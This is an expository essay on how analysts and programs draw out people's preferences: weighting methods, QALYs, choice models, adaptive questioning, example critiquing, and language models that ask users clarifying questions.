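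In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) describes a car buyer who says that price is 70 percent of the decision and that fuel economy, performance and style are 10 percent each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. With these weights, the cheapest car scores 7 out of 10, though it is no better than the others on anything but price, and the most expensive scores 3, though it is the best on everything else. Adjusting fully for the narrow range of prices cuts the weight on price to 18 percent, and the most expensive car wins easily.

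People tend to adjust their weights too little for the range of each attribute. The experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found this with both methods they tested. Fischer (1995) compared three methods, and Monat reports the results on a scale where 0 means people ignored the range and 1 means they adjusted fully. Asking directly about importance scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and questions about trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Even 0.62 may not be enough. In Monat's example, that much adjustment leaves a weight of 0.51 on price, and the cheapest car still ranks first by a small margin.

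Monat prefers to fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the buyer can imagine before asking about importance. This stops a $200 difference from taking up the whole scale, but the buyer still has to remember those extremes when she gives her weights. Asking Ana how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter commute seems safer, because the question states the amounts.

### The objectives people leave out

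An analyst's calculations leave out any objective that the person forgot to list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked 62 MBA students what mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had all made themselves. The students listed 7.4 objectives on average. When they were then shown a list of 28 possible objectives, they ticked an average of 13.6 as relevant to them, including 7.6 they had not listed themselves. About 71 percent had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest.

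People can overlook many of their own objectives even when they have time to think. Bond and colleagues gave 28 students who were looking for summer internships a week to list their objectives, and encouraged them to consult other people. The students still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked on a list they were given. They rated the missed ones 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of themselves.

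But a list can suggest objectives as well as remind people of them. A student who has never thought about meeting senior managers may see it on the list and decide it would be nice. The students didn't approve of everything, since they gave only 2.9 to mentoring other employees, an extra objective that none of them had mentioned. Still, the experiments can't distinguish objectives people had forgotten from ones they adopted on the spot. They also didn't test whether a longer list leads to better decisions.

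In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested six prompts meant to help people think of more objectives. They first asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 each on average, and then each received one of the prompts and tried to add more. Five of the prompts began by warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives on the first attempt.

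| Prompt | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list, without a warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The students rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones. However, they had been warned that the objectives people miss are just as important as those they list, which may have influenced the ratings.

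Showing people examples did not help. In another experiment, students who first saw four sample objectives later ticked 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 among students who saw none. The examples may have kept their attention on similar ideas. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write a list alone, try to double its length, and only then look at anyone else's.

### Twelve executives and a polluted lake

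When a decision affects many people, an analyst can take representatives of each group through the same steps. Practitioners often call this structured decision making. Keeney did the first part of it in 1995 for Seagate, a maker of disk drives that had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to turn them into one company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He first asked about their hopes for the company, then about its objectives for customers, shareholders, society and themselves. Afterwards he sent each executive a written list to correct.

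Bond and colleagues report that the executives' combined list had 39 specific objectives in eight categories. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, and only one had mentioned more than half. Contributing to society became one of the eight categories, although only one executive had brought it up. The group agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted to achieve, and Steve Luczo, who was building the company, wrote that it had helped to guide its decisions. But executives can agree that 39 things are desirable without giving anything up, so disagreements are more likely to appear when they have to decide how much weight each objective gets.

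Gregory and colleagues wanted to replace the willingness-to-pay surveys used after oil spills by taking groups through the whole process. Their example is a company that pollutes Lake Michigan. An analyst would meet three to ten groups, such as environmentalists and local businesses, with three to seven members each. Scientists would describe the damage, and the groups would say which parts of it mattered and why. Dead fish might spoil the beaches, reduce genetic diversity and cost fishermen their jobs. The groups would then score and weigh each kind of harm. Nobody would have to say how much they would pay, which Gregory and colleagues considered the wrong question when the polluter is liable.

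A court needs a figure in dollars, so the last step is to convert the points. If the loss of a ton of fish counts as 2 points and costs a fishery $5,000, then a point is worth $2,500, and damage of 400 points comes to $1 million.

This step is the weakest part of the proposal, and an experiment that Gregory and colleagues themselves describe suggests why. In 1979, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to rate how serious a death from various causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, but both groups gave nearly the same multiples, so the implied dollar values differed by a factor of about 100. Both groups rated a death caused by alcohol, for example, at about 0.9 times the standard. People may likewise agree on how bad each kind of damage to the lake is relative to the others, while the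 total in dollars depends on the conversion. If the analyst used the fall in house prices and found that a point was worth $10,000, the same damage would come to $4 million. Gregory and colleagues recommend converting at several places in the model, which would at least reveal the problem.

They would also replace a random sample of hundreds or thousands of people with fewer than 100 who think much harder. After going through the process, those people may hold views that the rest of the public does not share.

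Governments now use similar methods. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) tells officials to get preferences from stakeholders and facts from experts, and to keep the two separate. But when public money is involved, officials may use the method only to narrow a long list of options. They must then compare the remaining options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

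### Putting a number on a state of health

Health services have to compare treatments that extend life with treatments that improve it. Many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies the length of a life by a number for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Morton explains that they multiply rather than add because, if quality added a fixed number of points, zero extra years in perfect health would be worth something.

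The standard gamble is one way to put a number on a state of health. An analyst asks Ana to imagine living with constant back pain, then offers her a treatment that will either restore her to full health or kill her at once. The analyst varies the odds until she cannot choose between the treatment and the pain. If that happens at an 85 percent chance of full health, the value of living with the pain is 0.85, by the same reasoning that put tea at 0.7 on a scale from juice to coffee. The other common method is the time trade-off, in which she gives up years of life instead of risking death. If ten years with back pain seem as good to her as seven healthy years, the value is 7/10, or 0.70.

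A treatment that cures the pain for ten years gains 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 QALYs by the first method and 10 × 0.30 = 3 by the second. If the treatment costs $30,000, each QALY costs $20,000 by the first method and $10,000 by the second.

Ana can give both answers without being careless, because they also depend on how she feels about risk and time. In the gamble, she may give a 15 percent chance of death more weight than its probability warrants. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 from choices about money gives an 85 percent chance of winning a weight of about 0.65. If the curve applied to Ana's choices about health, living with the pain would have a value of about 0.65. In the time trade-off, she gives up the last years of the period, which may matter less to her than the next few. If each year counts 5 percent less than the one before, seven healthy years have about 75 percent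 of the value of ten, so living with the pain has a value of about 0.75. With both corrections, the time trade-off gives the higher value instead of the lower one. To reconcile the two methods, an analyst therefore has to know how Ana feels about risk and time, and the right corrections will differ from person to person.

National health services mostly avoid the problem by settling on one method. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each, which makes 243 possible states. In 1993, researchers at the University of York had about 3,000 British adults value a selection of these states by time trade-offs over ten years, and used a statistical model to fill in the rest. In the resulting British values, someone with moderate pain and some trouble with usual activities,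 but no other problems, gets

1 − 0.081 − 0.123 − 0.036 = 0.76,

where 0.081 is a deduction for any departure from full health, 0.123 is for the pain and 0.036 for the trouble with activities. The worst state gets −0.594, because people considered it worse than being dead. A newer version has five levels and 3,125 states, and its national studies usually combine time trade-offs with choices between pairs of states.

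Using the same method and the same ten years for everyone makes treatments comparable, and averaging evens out some of the differences between people. But neither shows that 0.70 is a better answer than 0.85. And the average describes what the public thinks of back pain, which may be a poor guide to whether Ana should have an operation for hers.

### Helping patients decide

Doctors can help a patient make her own decision by using a decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options and their likely benefits and harms, and helps her think about which of these matter most to her. The 2024 update of *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 adults and 71 decisions, including surgery, cancer screening and long-term medication.

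In a Cochrane review of 209 trials, patients with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as those with usual care to make an informed choice that fitted their stated values. If 40 out of 100 patients would make such a choice with usual care, about 70 would with an aid. The uncertainty is considerable, with a plausible range of 1.44 to 2.13, and only 21 of the trials measured this outcome. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderately certain.

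The evidence on other outcomes is stronger. Patients who used an aid scored 12 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100, and were nearly twice as likely to understand the risks accurately. They felt clearer about their values, and fewer of them left the decision to the doctor. Aids used during a consultation lengthened it by only a minute and a half. Patients with and without an aid regretted their decisions about equally. This is reassuring because students who analysed their reasons for choosing a poster were later less satisfied with it.

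It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from helping patients with their values. The trials compared whole decision aids with usual care, which sometimes meant no information at all, so the information in the aids alone may account for much of the improvement. A match between a patient's values and her choice is also ambiguous, because the aid could have helped her follow values she already had or led her to form values and then choose in line with them. A trial could test whether patients chose well by measuring whether they later got the health outcomes they had said they wanted, but Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* notes that no trial did this.

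### Does the analyst supply the answer?

An analyst decides how to divide up the problem, which prompts to use and how to ask about weights, so critics can reasonably object that the resulting preference is the analyst's rather than the client's. Gregory and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that every method affects the values it elicits and that theirs surely would too, in ways nobody can predict exactly. But they argue that the analyst writes down each step, so other people can see what the participants took into account and challenge it, which they can't do with a single answer to a willingness-to-pay question.

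Analysts also rely on consistency checks. If someone says that improvement A is twice as good as B, and B four times as good as C, the analyst asks whether A is eight times as good as C. This will catch careless answers, but passing the check is weak evidence that the numbers reflect anything she wanted beforehand, because she can multiply two by four in her head. And people who first considered an arbitrary price for a noise then gave prices that were consistent with each other.

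A tougher check is to elicit the weights again by a different method, preferably without reminding the client of the first set. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (2001), people chose their own options and attributes, then weighted the attributes by five methods. Monat describes a 2001 comparison of weighting methods that found no clear winner. The choice of method still matters, because Fischer found that people who rated importance directly almost ignored the attributes' ranges, while people who made trade-offs did not. When two methods disagree, the client can look at both answers and say which she accepts. She then at least knows that she has a choice to make, though her decision can still be influenced.

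The most useful defence is to check whether the disputed judgements change the result. If Hill Road comes first under every set of weights Ana finds reasonable, the analyst's choice of method doesn't affect which flat she should take. If it comes first when she starts from the worst flat but not when she starts from the best, she has no settled ranking, and the analyst should tell her so. Even then, the result depends on the list of objectives. If nobody asked Ana about noise, varying the weights won't reveal that she can't sleep beside a busy road.

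## What can be learned from choices between examples?

An analyst using swing weights asks Ana how good one improvement is compared with another, and she has to give an answer such as "60 percent as good", which she never has to do when looking for a flat. Jonker (2012) gives the example of someone saying "I like 30 days of vacation 2.5 times better than 28 days". Few people could say that with any confidence, but most have some practice at choosing between flats, jobs or holidays. The analyst can therefore show Ana pairs of flats, ask which she would take, and work out the weights from her answers.

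Suppose two flats differ only in rent and commute. Flat A costs $1,000 a month and has a 40-minute commute, and flat B costs $1,150 and has a 20-minute commute. If Ana takes B, saving 20 minutes is worth at least $150 a month to her, or $7.50 a minute. If she would have refused B at $1,200, each minute saved is worth at most $10 a month. Each choice narrows the range without her having to name a figure.

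This works perfectly only if she never contradicts herself. If she takes B today and A tomorrow, no single value of a minute fits both choices, so the analyst needs a model that allows for some inconsistency.

### From choices to weights

In a random utility model, the value of each option has two parts. One part, V, depends on features the analyst can measure, such as rent. The other is random and covers everything else, including Ana's mood and details the analyst doesn't know about. Ana chooses the option with the higher total, which is usually but not always the one with the higher V.

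The psychologist Louis Thurstone used this idea in the 1920s. The economist Daniel McFadden later developed a practical version called the logit model, which he set out in a working paper (McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*). If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, then

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(V(B) − V(A))),

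where e is about 2.718. Suppose V falls by 0.01 for each dollar of rent and by 0.05 for each minute of commuting. A minute is then worth 0.05/0.01 = $5. Flat A has a V of −10 − 2 = −12, and flat B has a V of −11.5 − 1 = −12.5. The difference is 0.5, so Ana chooses A about 62 percent of the time. The table shows what happens if B's rent changes.

| Rent of flat B | V(A) − V(B) | Chance of choosing A |
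|---|---|---|
| $1,050 | −0.5 | 38% |
| $1,100 | 0 | 50% |
| $1,150 | 0.5 | 62% |
| $1,300 | 2 | 88% |

The analyst works in the other direction, from the choices to the weights. In the logit model, A's advantage, V(A) − V(B), equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. Odds of 38 to 62 give about −0.5, and odds of 62 to 38 give about 0.5. Raising B's rent from $1,050 to $1,150 therefore raises A's advantage by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5, so each dollar counts for 0.01. At $1,150, the difference in rent gives A an advantage of 1.5, but its total advantage is 0.5, so its extra 20 minutes of commuting must count for 1 against it, or 0.05 per minute. With more features and messier data, a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

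Only the ratio of the weights has a simple meaning. If both weights doubled, a minute would still be worth $5, but Ana would choose A 73 percent of the time. Large weights can therefore mean that she cares a lot about rent and commuting, or just that she chooses consistently.

The 62 percent is ambiguous too. It could describe one person who wavers and chooses A 62 percent of the time, or a city where 62 percent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. A landlord forecasting demand may not need to know which, but someone advising Ana does. Developers who train language models on people's ratings of pairs of answers commonly use the same equation, with a score for each answer in place of V.

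The simple model also handles similar options badly. Suppose B's landlord offers a second flat identical to B. People who preferred A to B have no reason to change their minds, so A should keep about 62 percent of the choices. But in the logit model, the ratio between the chances of any two options never depends on what else is available. A's share falls to 45 percent, and the two copies of B get 27 percent each. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called this property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They proposed a model in which the random parts of similar options can move together. (This is the same Jerry Hausman who later attacked contingent valuation.)

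### Forecasting a railway before it opened

McFadden tested his approach on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), then under construction around San Francisco. Planners usually predicted traffic with a formula borrowed from physics, in which the flow between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that his team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel." They surveyed individual travellers in 1972 and 1973 and modelled how each chose between the available ways to travel.

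The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of trips to work. McFadden's team predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent.

McFadden admitted that his team's accurate forecast of BART ridership was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. Errors in different weights can cancel out, so one accurate total is weak evidence that the weights are right. If BART had run more buses to its stations, the model might have predicted the effect badly.

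### Options that nobody sells

Real choices often don't show how much people value each feature separately. If every flat near the centre is small and expensive, an analyst can't tell whether a tenant who lives further out wanted more space or a lower rent. There are also no real choices to study for a product that doesn't exist yet.

In conjoint analysis, market researchers describe made-up products that combine features in different ways, ask people to rate, rank or choose between them, and work out how much each feature contributes to people's preferences. In a discrete choice experiment, people only choose between the products, rather than rating or ranking them, and researchers usually analyse the answers with a random utility model. American companies often call this choice-based conjoint analysis.

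*The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* describes a typical design. Researchers defined a screening test by six features:

- the chance of getting bowel cancer;
- the chance of dying from it;
- the risk of complications;
- how patients must prepare;
- whether they need help getting home;
- how likely they are to need a further examination.

Each feature had three levels, so there were 729 possible tests and more than 265,000 possible pairs. The researchers used 32 pairs, divided into four sets of eight, and each person answered only one set. Everyone also saw a ninth pair in which one test was plainly better, which helped identify careless answers.

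Researchers can learn so much from 32 pairs because they assume that the values of the features mostly add up. If a feature is worth more in some combinations than in others, like extra space that is useful for parties only if the house is cheap, researchers using a small design can credit the effect to the wrong feature, and they may not be able to detect the mistake from the same data.

Researchers learn more from each choice if the two options differ on every feature, but such comparisons are tiring. People may start to pick whichever option is cheapest, and the model's estimate of how much they care about price will then be too high.

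### How well the experiments predict real choices

*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 studies that compared predictions from choice experiments with what people did, such as whether they had a flu vaccination. In the ten studies that could be pooled, the predictions were correct for 89 percent of the people who took up a treatment or service, but for only 52 percent of those who did not.

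Suppose 40 out of 100 patients will have a vaccination. At these rates, an experiment would predict vaccination for about 36 of those 40, but also for 29 of the 60 who won't have it. A clinic relying on these predictions would prepare for about 65 patients instead of 40. We would expect hypothetical bias to cause this kind of overestimate, since people can agree to a vaccination in a survey without having to turn up.

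These figures are averages, and results varied widely between studies. The plausible range for the second figure is 32 to 72 percent. Experiments in clinical settings were better at identifying people who would decline, perhaps because the decision felt more real there.

Better modelling may help predict individual choices. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019) describes six experiments on flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening. The most promising combination of design and model correctly predicted more than 93 percent of individual choices. The model allowed for differences in what people wanted and how consistently they chose. But the researchers identified this combination by comparing several on the same data, so it might predict less accurately for new patients.

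None of these results shows that the estimated trade-offs are right. Haghani and colleagues found that choice experiments often get them about right. In health, however, Zhang and colleagues found no study that had checked them against real behaviour. For food, *Measurement and Modeling of Sustainable Food Choice and Purchasing Behavior* found only four studies with any measure of behaviour, and two of those relied on people's own accounts.

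If researchers can supply the product, a simpler remedy is to pick one of the participant's choices at random and have her buy what she chose. According to *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world*, people in such experiments are willing to pay less than people who choose hypothetically, and their choices predict sales better.

### Choosing the next question

Choice experiments give most people a set of questions fixed in advance. But if Ana has already said she would never live more than half an hour from work, asking her to compare two flats farther away than that wastes her time. A program can instead choose each question based on her earlier answers.

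One way to choose a question is by its expected value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the decision on average. Suppose the program estimates that a minute is worth between $5 and $10 to Ana, with every value in that range equally likely. At the average of $7.50, flats A and B are equally good, so the program might as well recommend A. The table shows how much she would gain from each of three possible questions.

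| Is a minute worth more than... | Chance of a yes | Recommendation after a yes | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 80% | B, better by $10 a month on average | $8.00 |
| $7.50 | 50% | B, better by $25 a month on average | $12.50 |
| $9 | 20% | B, better by $40 a month on average | $8.00 |

If she says no, the program still recommends A, so she gains nothing. The middle question is best. A question about $4 would be useless because the program already has the answer.

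With only two flats, the program could get the same result by asking Ana which she prefers. The method is more useful with thousands of flats, because one answer about commuting changes the ranking of all of them.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this approach to prenatal testing. The tests available at the time could detect Down's syndrome but raised the risk of miscarriage. Doctors commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the best decision depended heavily on how she felt about each outcome. The model had 108 possible outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one.

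Their program starts with the range of values that other women have expressed. It then asks whichever standard gamble question should improve its recommendation most, rather than asking about one outcome until the patient is indifferent between that outcome and the gamble. It stops when its recommendation is unlikely to be much worse than the best one.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on values that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study. With a lenient stopping rule, it needed an average of two to four questions, depending on the woman's age. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, its recommendations fell short of the ideal by 0.01 to 0.04 on average, but by 0.28 in the worst case. A stricter rule required six to nine questions and cut the worst shortfall to 0.087. The questions were usually well away from the woman's point of indifference, so they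 should have been fairly easy to answer.

### When no single question helps

A program that plans only one question ahead can stop asking questions too soon. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example, restated here in terms of holidays. Six resorts surround a lake. Two neighbouring resorts are worth about 0.95 each to a customer, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each. The program hasn't been told which two she prefers. It can book her on a tour that ends at one of two neighbouring resorts, with an equal chance of each, or send her to a reliable hotel worth 0.75.

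Suppose the program asks about one resort and learns that she would love it. Her other favourite must be next to it, on one side or the other. A tour is worth 0.95 if the program guesses the right side and 0.5 if it guesses wrong. The average is 0.725, so the hotel is still better. A no would not make any tour better than the hotel either. Since no single answer could change its recommendation, the program assigns no value to asking and books the hotel. But after a yes, a second question about one of the neighbouring resorts would show which tour is worth 0.95.

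Boutilier therefore treats elicitation as a sequence of decisions. At each step the program can ask a question or make a recommendation, and a question's value depends partly on what the program could ask next. He uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when an important fact is hidden, in this case what the customer wants. The program applies a penalty for each question and allows for a 3 percent chance that an answer is wrong.

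Planning ahead is much harder to compute, so Boutilier had to use approximations. In his early tests, the program usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked questions that made no sense.

### Limiting the worst mistake

These programs need to know how likely a new customer is to have each possible set of preferences. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, argue that this information is often hard to get, and propose a method that requires only a range for each value. The regret of choosing option x is how much better the best alternative could turn out to be. For every utility function u that fits the person's answers and every alternative y, the program calculates

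u(y) − u(x).

The largest result is the maximum regret of x. The program recommends the option whose maximum regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret.

Suppose we know only that a minute is worth between $5 and $10 to Ana. At $10, B is better than A by $50 a month, and at $5, A is better than B by $50, so either flat could be the wrong choice by up to $50 a month. Asking Ana whether a minute is worth more than $7.50 to her is enough to choose between them. If she says yes, B is better, and if she says no, A is at least as good.

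Now add flat C, which costs $1,070 and has a 30-minute commute.

| Flat | Monthly loss if a minute is worth $5 | Monthly loss if a minute is worth $10 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| B | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| C | $20 | $20 | $20 |

The program recommends flat C because it can never be more than $20 worse than the best of the three, even though it is the best only if a minute is worth between $7 and $8. If Ana then says that a minute is worth more than $7.50, the program switches to B, which can now be at most $5 worse than the best. If she doesn't care about $5, the program can stop there.

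One objection is that the rule is too cautious. If a minute is almost certainly worth $5 to Ana, A is the sensible choice, and the rule protects against something that probably won't happen. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a good average result doesn't help someone who gets a bad recommendation, and that a few well-chosen questions usually make the maximum regret small anyway.

They tested this with simulated customers who were renting cars. The program had to learn about 150 separate values, and at first the car it recommended could be about 18 percent less valuable to the customer than the best one. After 80 questions, that gap was below 2 percent. The best strategies asked about cars that were still in contention, such as the recommended car and the rival that could cause the most regret. Always asking about the most uncertain value worked less well, because that value may not affect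 which car to choose. But few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car, and the simulated customers never made mistakes.

### Finding out by objecting

People often discover a preference when they see an option that violates it. In example critiquing, a program shows the user a few options and she objects to them, for instance by asking for something closer to work. The program adds each objection to its model of her preferences and shows new options. She decides which features to talk about, so she doesn't have to answer questions about preferences she hasn't formed.

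*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) illustrates this with a student looking for a home. She begins by asking for the lowest rent. She would also like an unfurnished place within 10 minutes of the university, but hasn't said so. The table shows four of the homes in the example.

| Home | Rent (Swiss francs) | Minutes to university | Furnished |
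|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 400 | 17 | Yes |
| First apartment | 600 | 14 | No |
| Studio | 600 | 5 | No |
| Second apartment | 800 | 7 | No |

The program shows her the room, and she objects that it is furnished. It then shows her the first apartment, and she objects that it is too far away. If the program has stored both objections, it next offers the studio, which suits her best. If it only looks for something similar to the last home, it offers the second apartment instead. When she says that this one is too expensive, the program goes back to the first apartment, and she never sees the studio.

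Asking questions in a fixed order can also mislead her. If the program first asks what type of home she wants, she may say an apartment, because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished, and so rule out the studio. Pu and Kumar, in *Evaluating Example-based Search Tools*, describe a traveller near Geneva who has to be in Frankfurt by 3 pm. When a website asks for his departure time, he guesses 9 am and doesn't find a direct flight at noon that would have got him there in time.

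Pu and Kumar had 22 people search for student flats with a critiquing tool and with an ordinary list they could sort by one feature at a time. People found their favourite flat about equally fast with both. But when they had to find a flat that was closer or bigger while giving up only one other feature, they made far more mistakes with the list. These tasks had right answers, so the study shows that critiquing makes trade-offs easier to find. It does not show that people end up happier with their homes.

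A program that shows only the closest matches to a request may never prompt the most useful objections. Viappiani and colleagues imagine someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. If every laptop on the screen weighs about 3 kilograms, she may not realise that lighter ones exist, and so may never mention weight. So their program also suggests options that would appeal to her if she had a preference she hasn't yet mentioned.

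In a study of 40 people, the suggestions raised accuracy by up to 78 percent for about the same effort. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if the person kept it after looking through all the options. This is a good test of whether people found what they wanted by the end, but it can't show whether the suggestions reminded them of an existing preference or gave them a new one.

Showing options can also be an efficient way to ask questions. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask someone to choose from. A website can therefore sometimes use the same set of options to help a customer now and to learn more about her.

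### What the models take for granted

All of these methods depend on a list of features, and a missing feature can distort the weights of the others. Suppose a minute is worth $10 to Ana, but flat B is on a busy road and she would need $100 off the rent to put up with the noise. The shorter commute is worth $200 to her, while the extra rent and the noise cost her $250, so she chooses A. A program without noise on its list will estimate that a minute is worth less than $7.50 to her, and may then recommend quiet flats with long commutes that she doesn't want.

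Critiquing helps only if Ana can state her objection in terms the program can process. It can respond to "too far away", but not to a complaint about road noise if its database doesn't record noise. A talk by Boutilier (2009) describes methods that let users define their own features, and an open-ended question from a person or a language model might also reveal the problem. Neither will help if Ana can't say what bothers her.

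The programs also don't account for the effect of question order on people's answers. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge this effect, citing research in which the value people put on a state of health depended on the sequence of odds they considered. The first figure people saw also had a lasting influence on the price they put on an unpleasant noise. In an ordinary choice experiment, researchers can vary the order from person to person and average out some of the effect. A program that advises one person can't do this, and because it uses her first answers to choose later questions, a distortion in those answers can affect the rest of the interview.

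The regret method is especially vulnerable to this problem. Boutilier and colleagues say they ignore framing and the construction of preferences, and that their program never asks a question that could get an inconsistent answer. If Ana says by mistake that a minute is worth more than $7.50, the program permanently rules out every lower value. She never has a chance to contradict herself, so her answers will look consistent.

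A program that allows for errors can recover from a wrong answer. If it assumes 3 percent of answers are wrong, a yes to the question about $7.50 raises the probability it assigns to yes to 97 percent, and a later no to the same question brings it back to 50 percent. But this calculation treats the two errors as independent. If Ana misunderstands the question the same way both times, asking again only increases the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

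Random utility models correctly predict that people make more errors when options are close in value. However, the logit model assumes that only the difference in V affects the error rate. Shubatt and Yang found that, for the same difference in value, people make more mistakes when they have to give up more on one feature to gain on another. Perrault and Boutilier, in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, point out that people often answer more accurately about conditions they are experiencing or have recently experienced, so questions about heating in January are likely to get less accurate answers in July.

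Biased errors do the most damage. Suppose a minute is worth $5 to Ana, as in the first example, but in one choice out of five she saves effort by simply taking the cheaper flat. When B costs $1,050, this shortcut raises her chance of choosing A from 38 percent to about 50 percent. The analyst would then infer that saving 20 minutes is worth only $50 to her, or $2.50 a minute. Asking her more questions like these would not correct the estimate, because the shortcut would affect those answers too. The analyst could detect the shortcut by adding pairs in which the cheaper flat is much worse on everything else, since someone who is weighing the features should almost never choose it.

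## Can a conversation with a language model draw out unspoken preferences?

A flat-hunting program with no entry for road noise can't ask Ana about it or use the information if she brings it up. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do both, without anyone deciding in advance which features matter or how to measure them. It can ask what has put her off flats in the past. If she says that lorries kept her awake in her last flat, it can infer that she wouldn't want to live above a bus depot either.

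This should help with preferences that Ana has but hasn't mentioned. It is less clear that it helps with preferences she can't put into words or hasn't formed, because she still has to reply in words.

### Five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation. They first posted the work in 2023 and mostly used GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. The goal is to maximise

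α × accuracy − β × effort,

where accuracy is how well the model can predict a person's judgements afterwards, effort is what the questions cost her, and α and β say how much each matters. In the experiments, everyone had up to five minutes, and the researchers compared how accurate the predictions became.

GPT-4 asked each person one of three kinds of question:

- examples to judge, such as whether she would read a particular article about fusion cooking;
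- yes-or-no questions, such as whether she enjoys articles about health;
- open-ended questions, such as what she does in her free time and why.

Other participants spent the time writing a description of their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled real news stories as interesting or not. All 388 participants then judged test cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from their earlier responses.

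| Task | Test cases | Open-ended questions compared with written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which articles would you read? | 16 | More accurate |
| When is it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread? | 28 | About the same |
| What does a valid email address look like? | 54 | More accurate |

If GPT-4 gave an 80 percent chance that someone would like an article, it scored 0.8 if she did and 0.2 if she didn't. The researchers also gave credit for learning quickly. Counting only the predictions after five minutes, the questions usually still scored higher, but the difference was not always statistically significant, so part of their advantage came from learning faster.

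People found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less. They said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, especially in the tasks about stolen bread and email addresses. People who wrote descriptions tended to overestimate how much they had covered. In the task about articles, their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 after they saw the test cases. In the email task, one person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

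A written description is therefore a weak baseline. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people conveyed their preferences better by making choices than by writing instructions for an AI system, and that as few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the instructions did. But in the task about articles, open-ended questions also did better than labelling news stories. One reason may be that a label doesn't show why someone likes an article. Someone who likes an article about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve her serve, and asking her can reveal which.

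### Training a model to ask

Li and colleagues simply instructed GPT-4 to ask informative questions. They also tried Mixtral, a model that anyone can download, but it tended to get stuck on one topic. After one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, it asked about articles on how running might build resilience in an emergency.

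Researchers have since trained models to ask better questions. Training takes far more conversations than they could hold with real people, so another language model usually simulates the user. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start from a full profile of someone's taste in films and delete one item at a time, the most specific first. They then train a model to ask the question that would restore each missing item, so it learns to ask about genres before directors. They tested the model only on simulated users.

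M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also tested their model on people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a small language model for every detail it recovered by questioning a simulated user. The model learned through practice which questions had a high value of information, rather than calculating that value. It recovered 28 percent of the hidden details before training and 78 percent afterwards, with the same number of questions. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the improvement came from the questions and answers.

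The researchers then had 76 people describe six photographs each, three to the original model and three to the trained one. The participants answered questions for as long as they liked, and the model then wrote a full description for an image generator.

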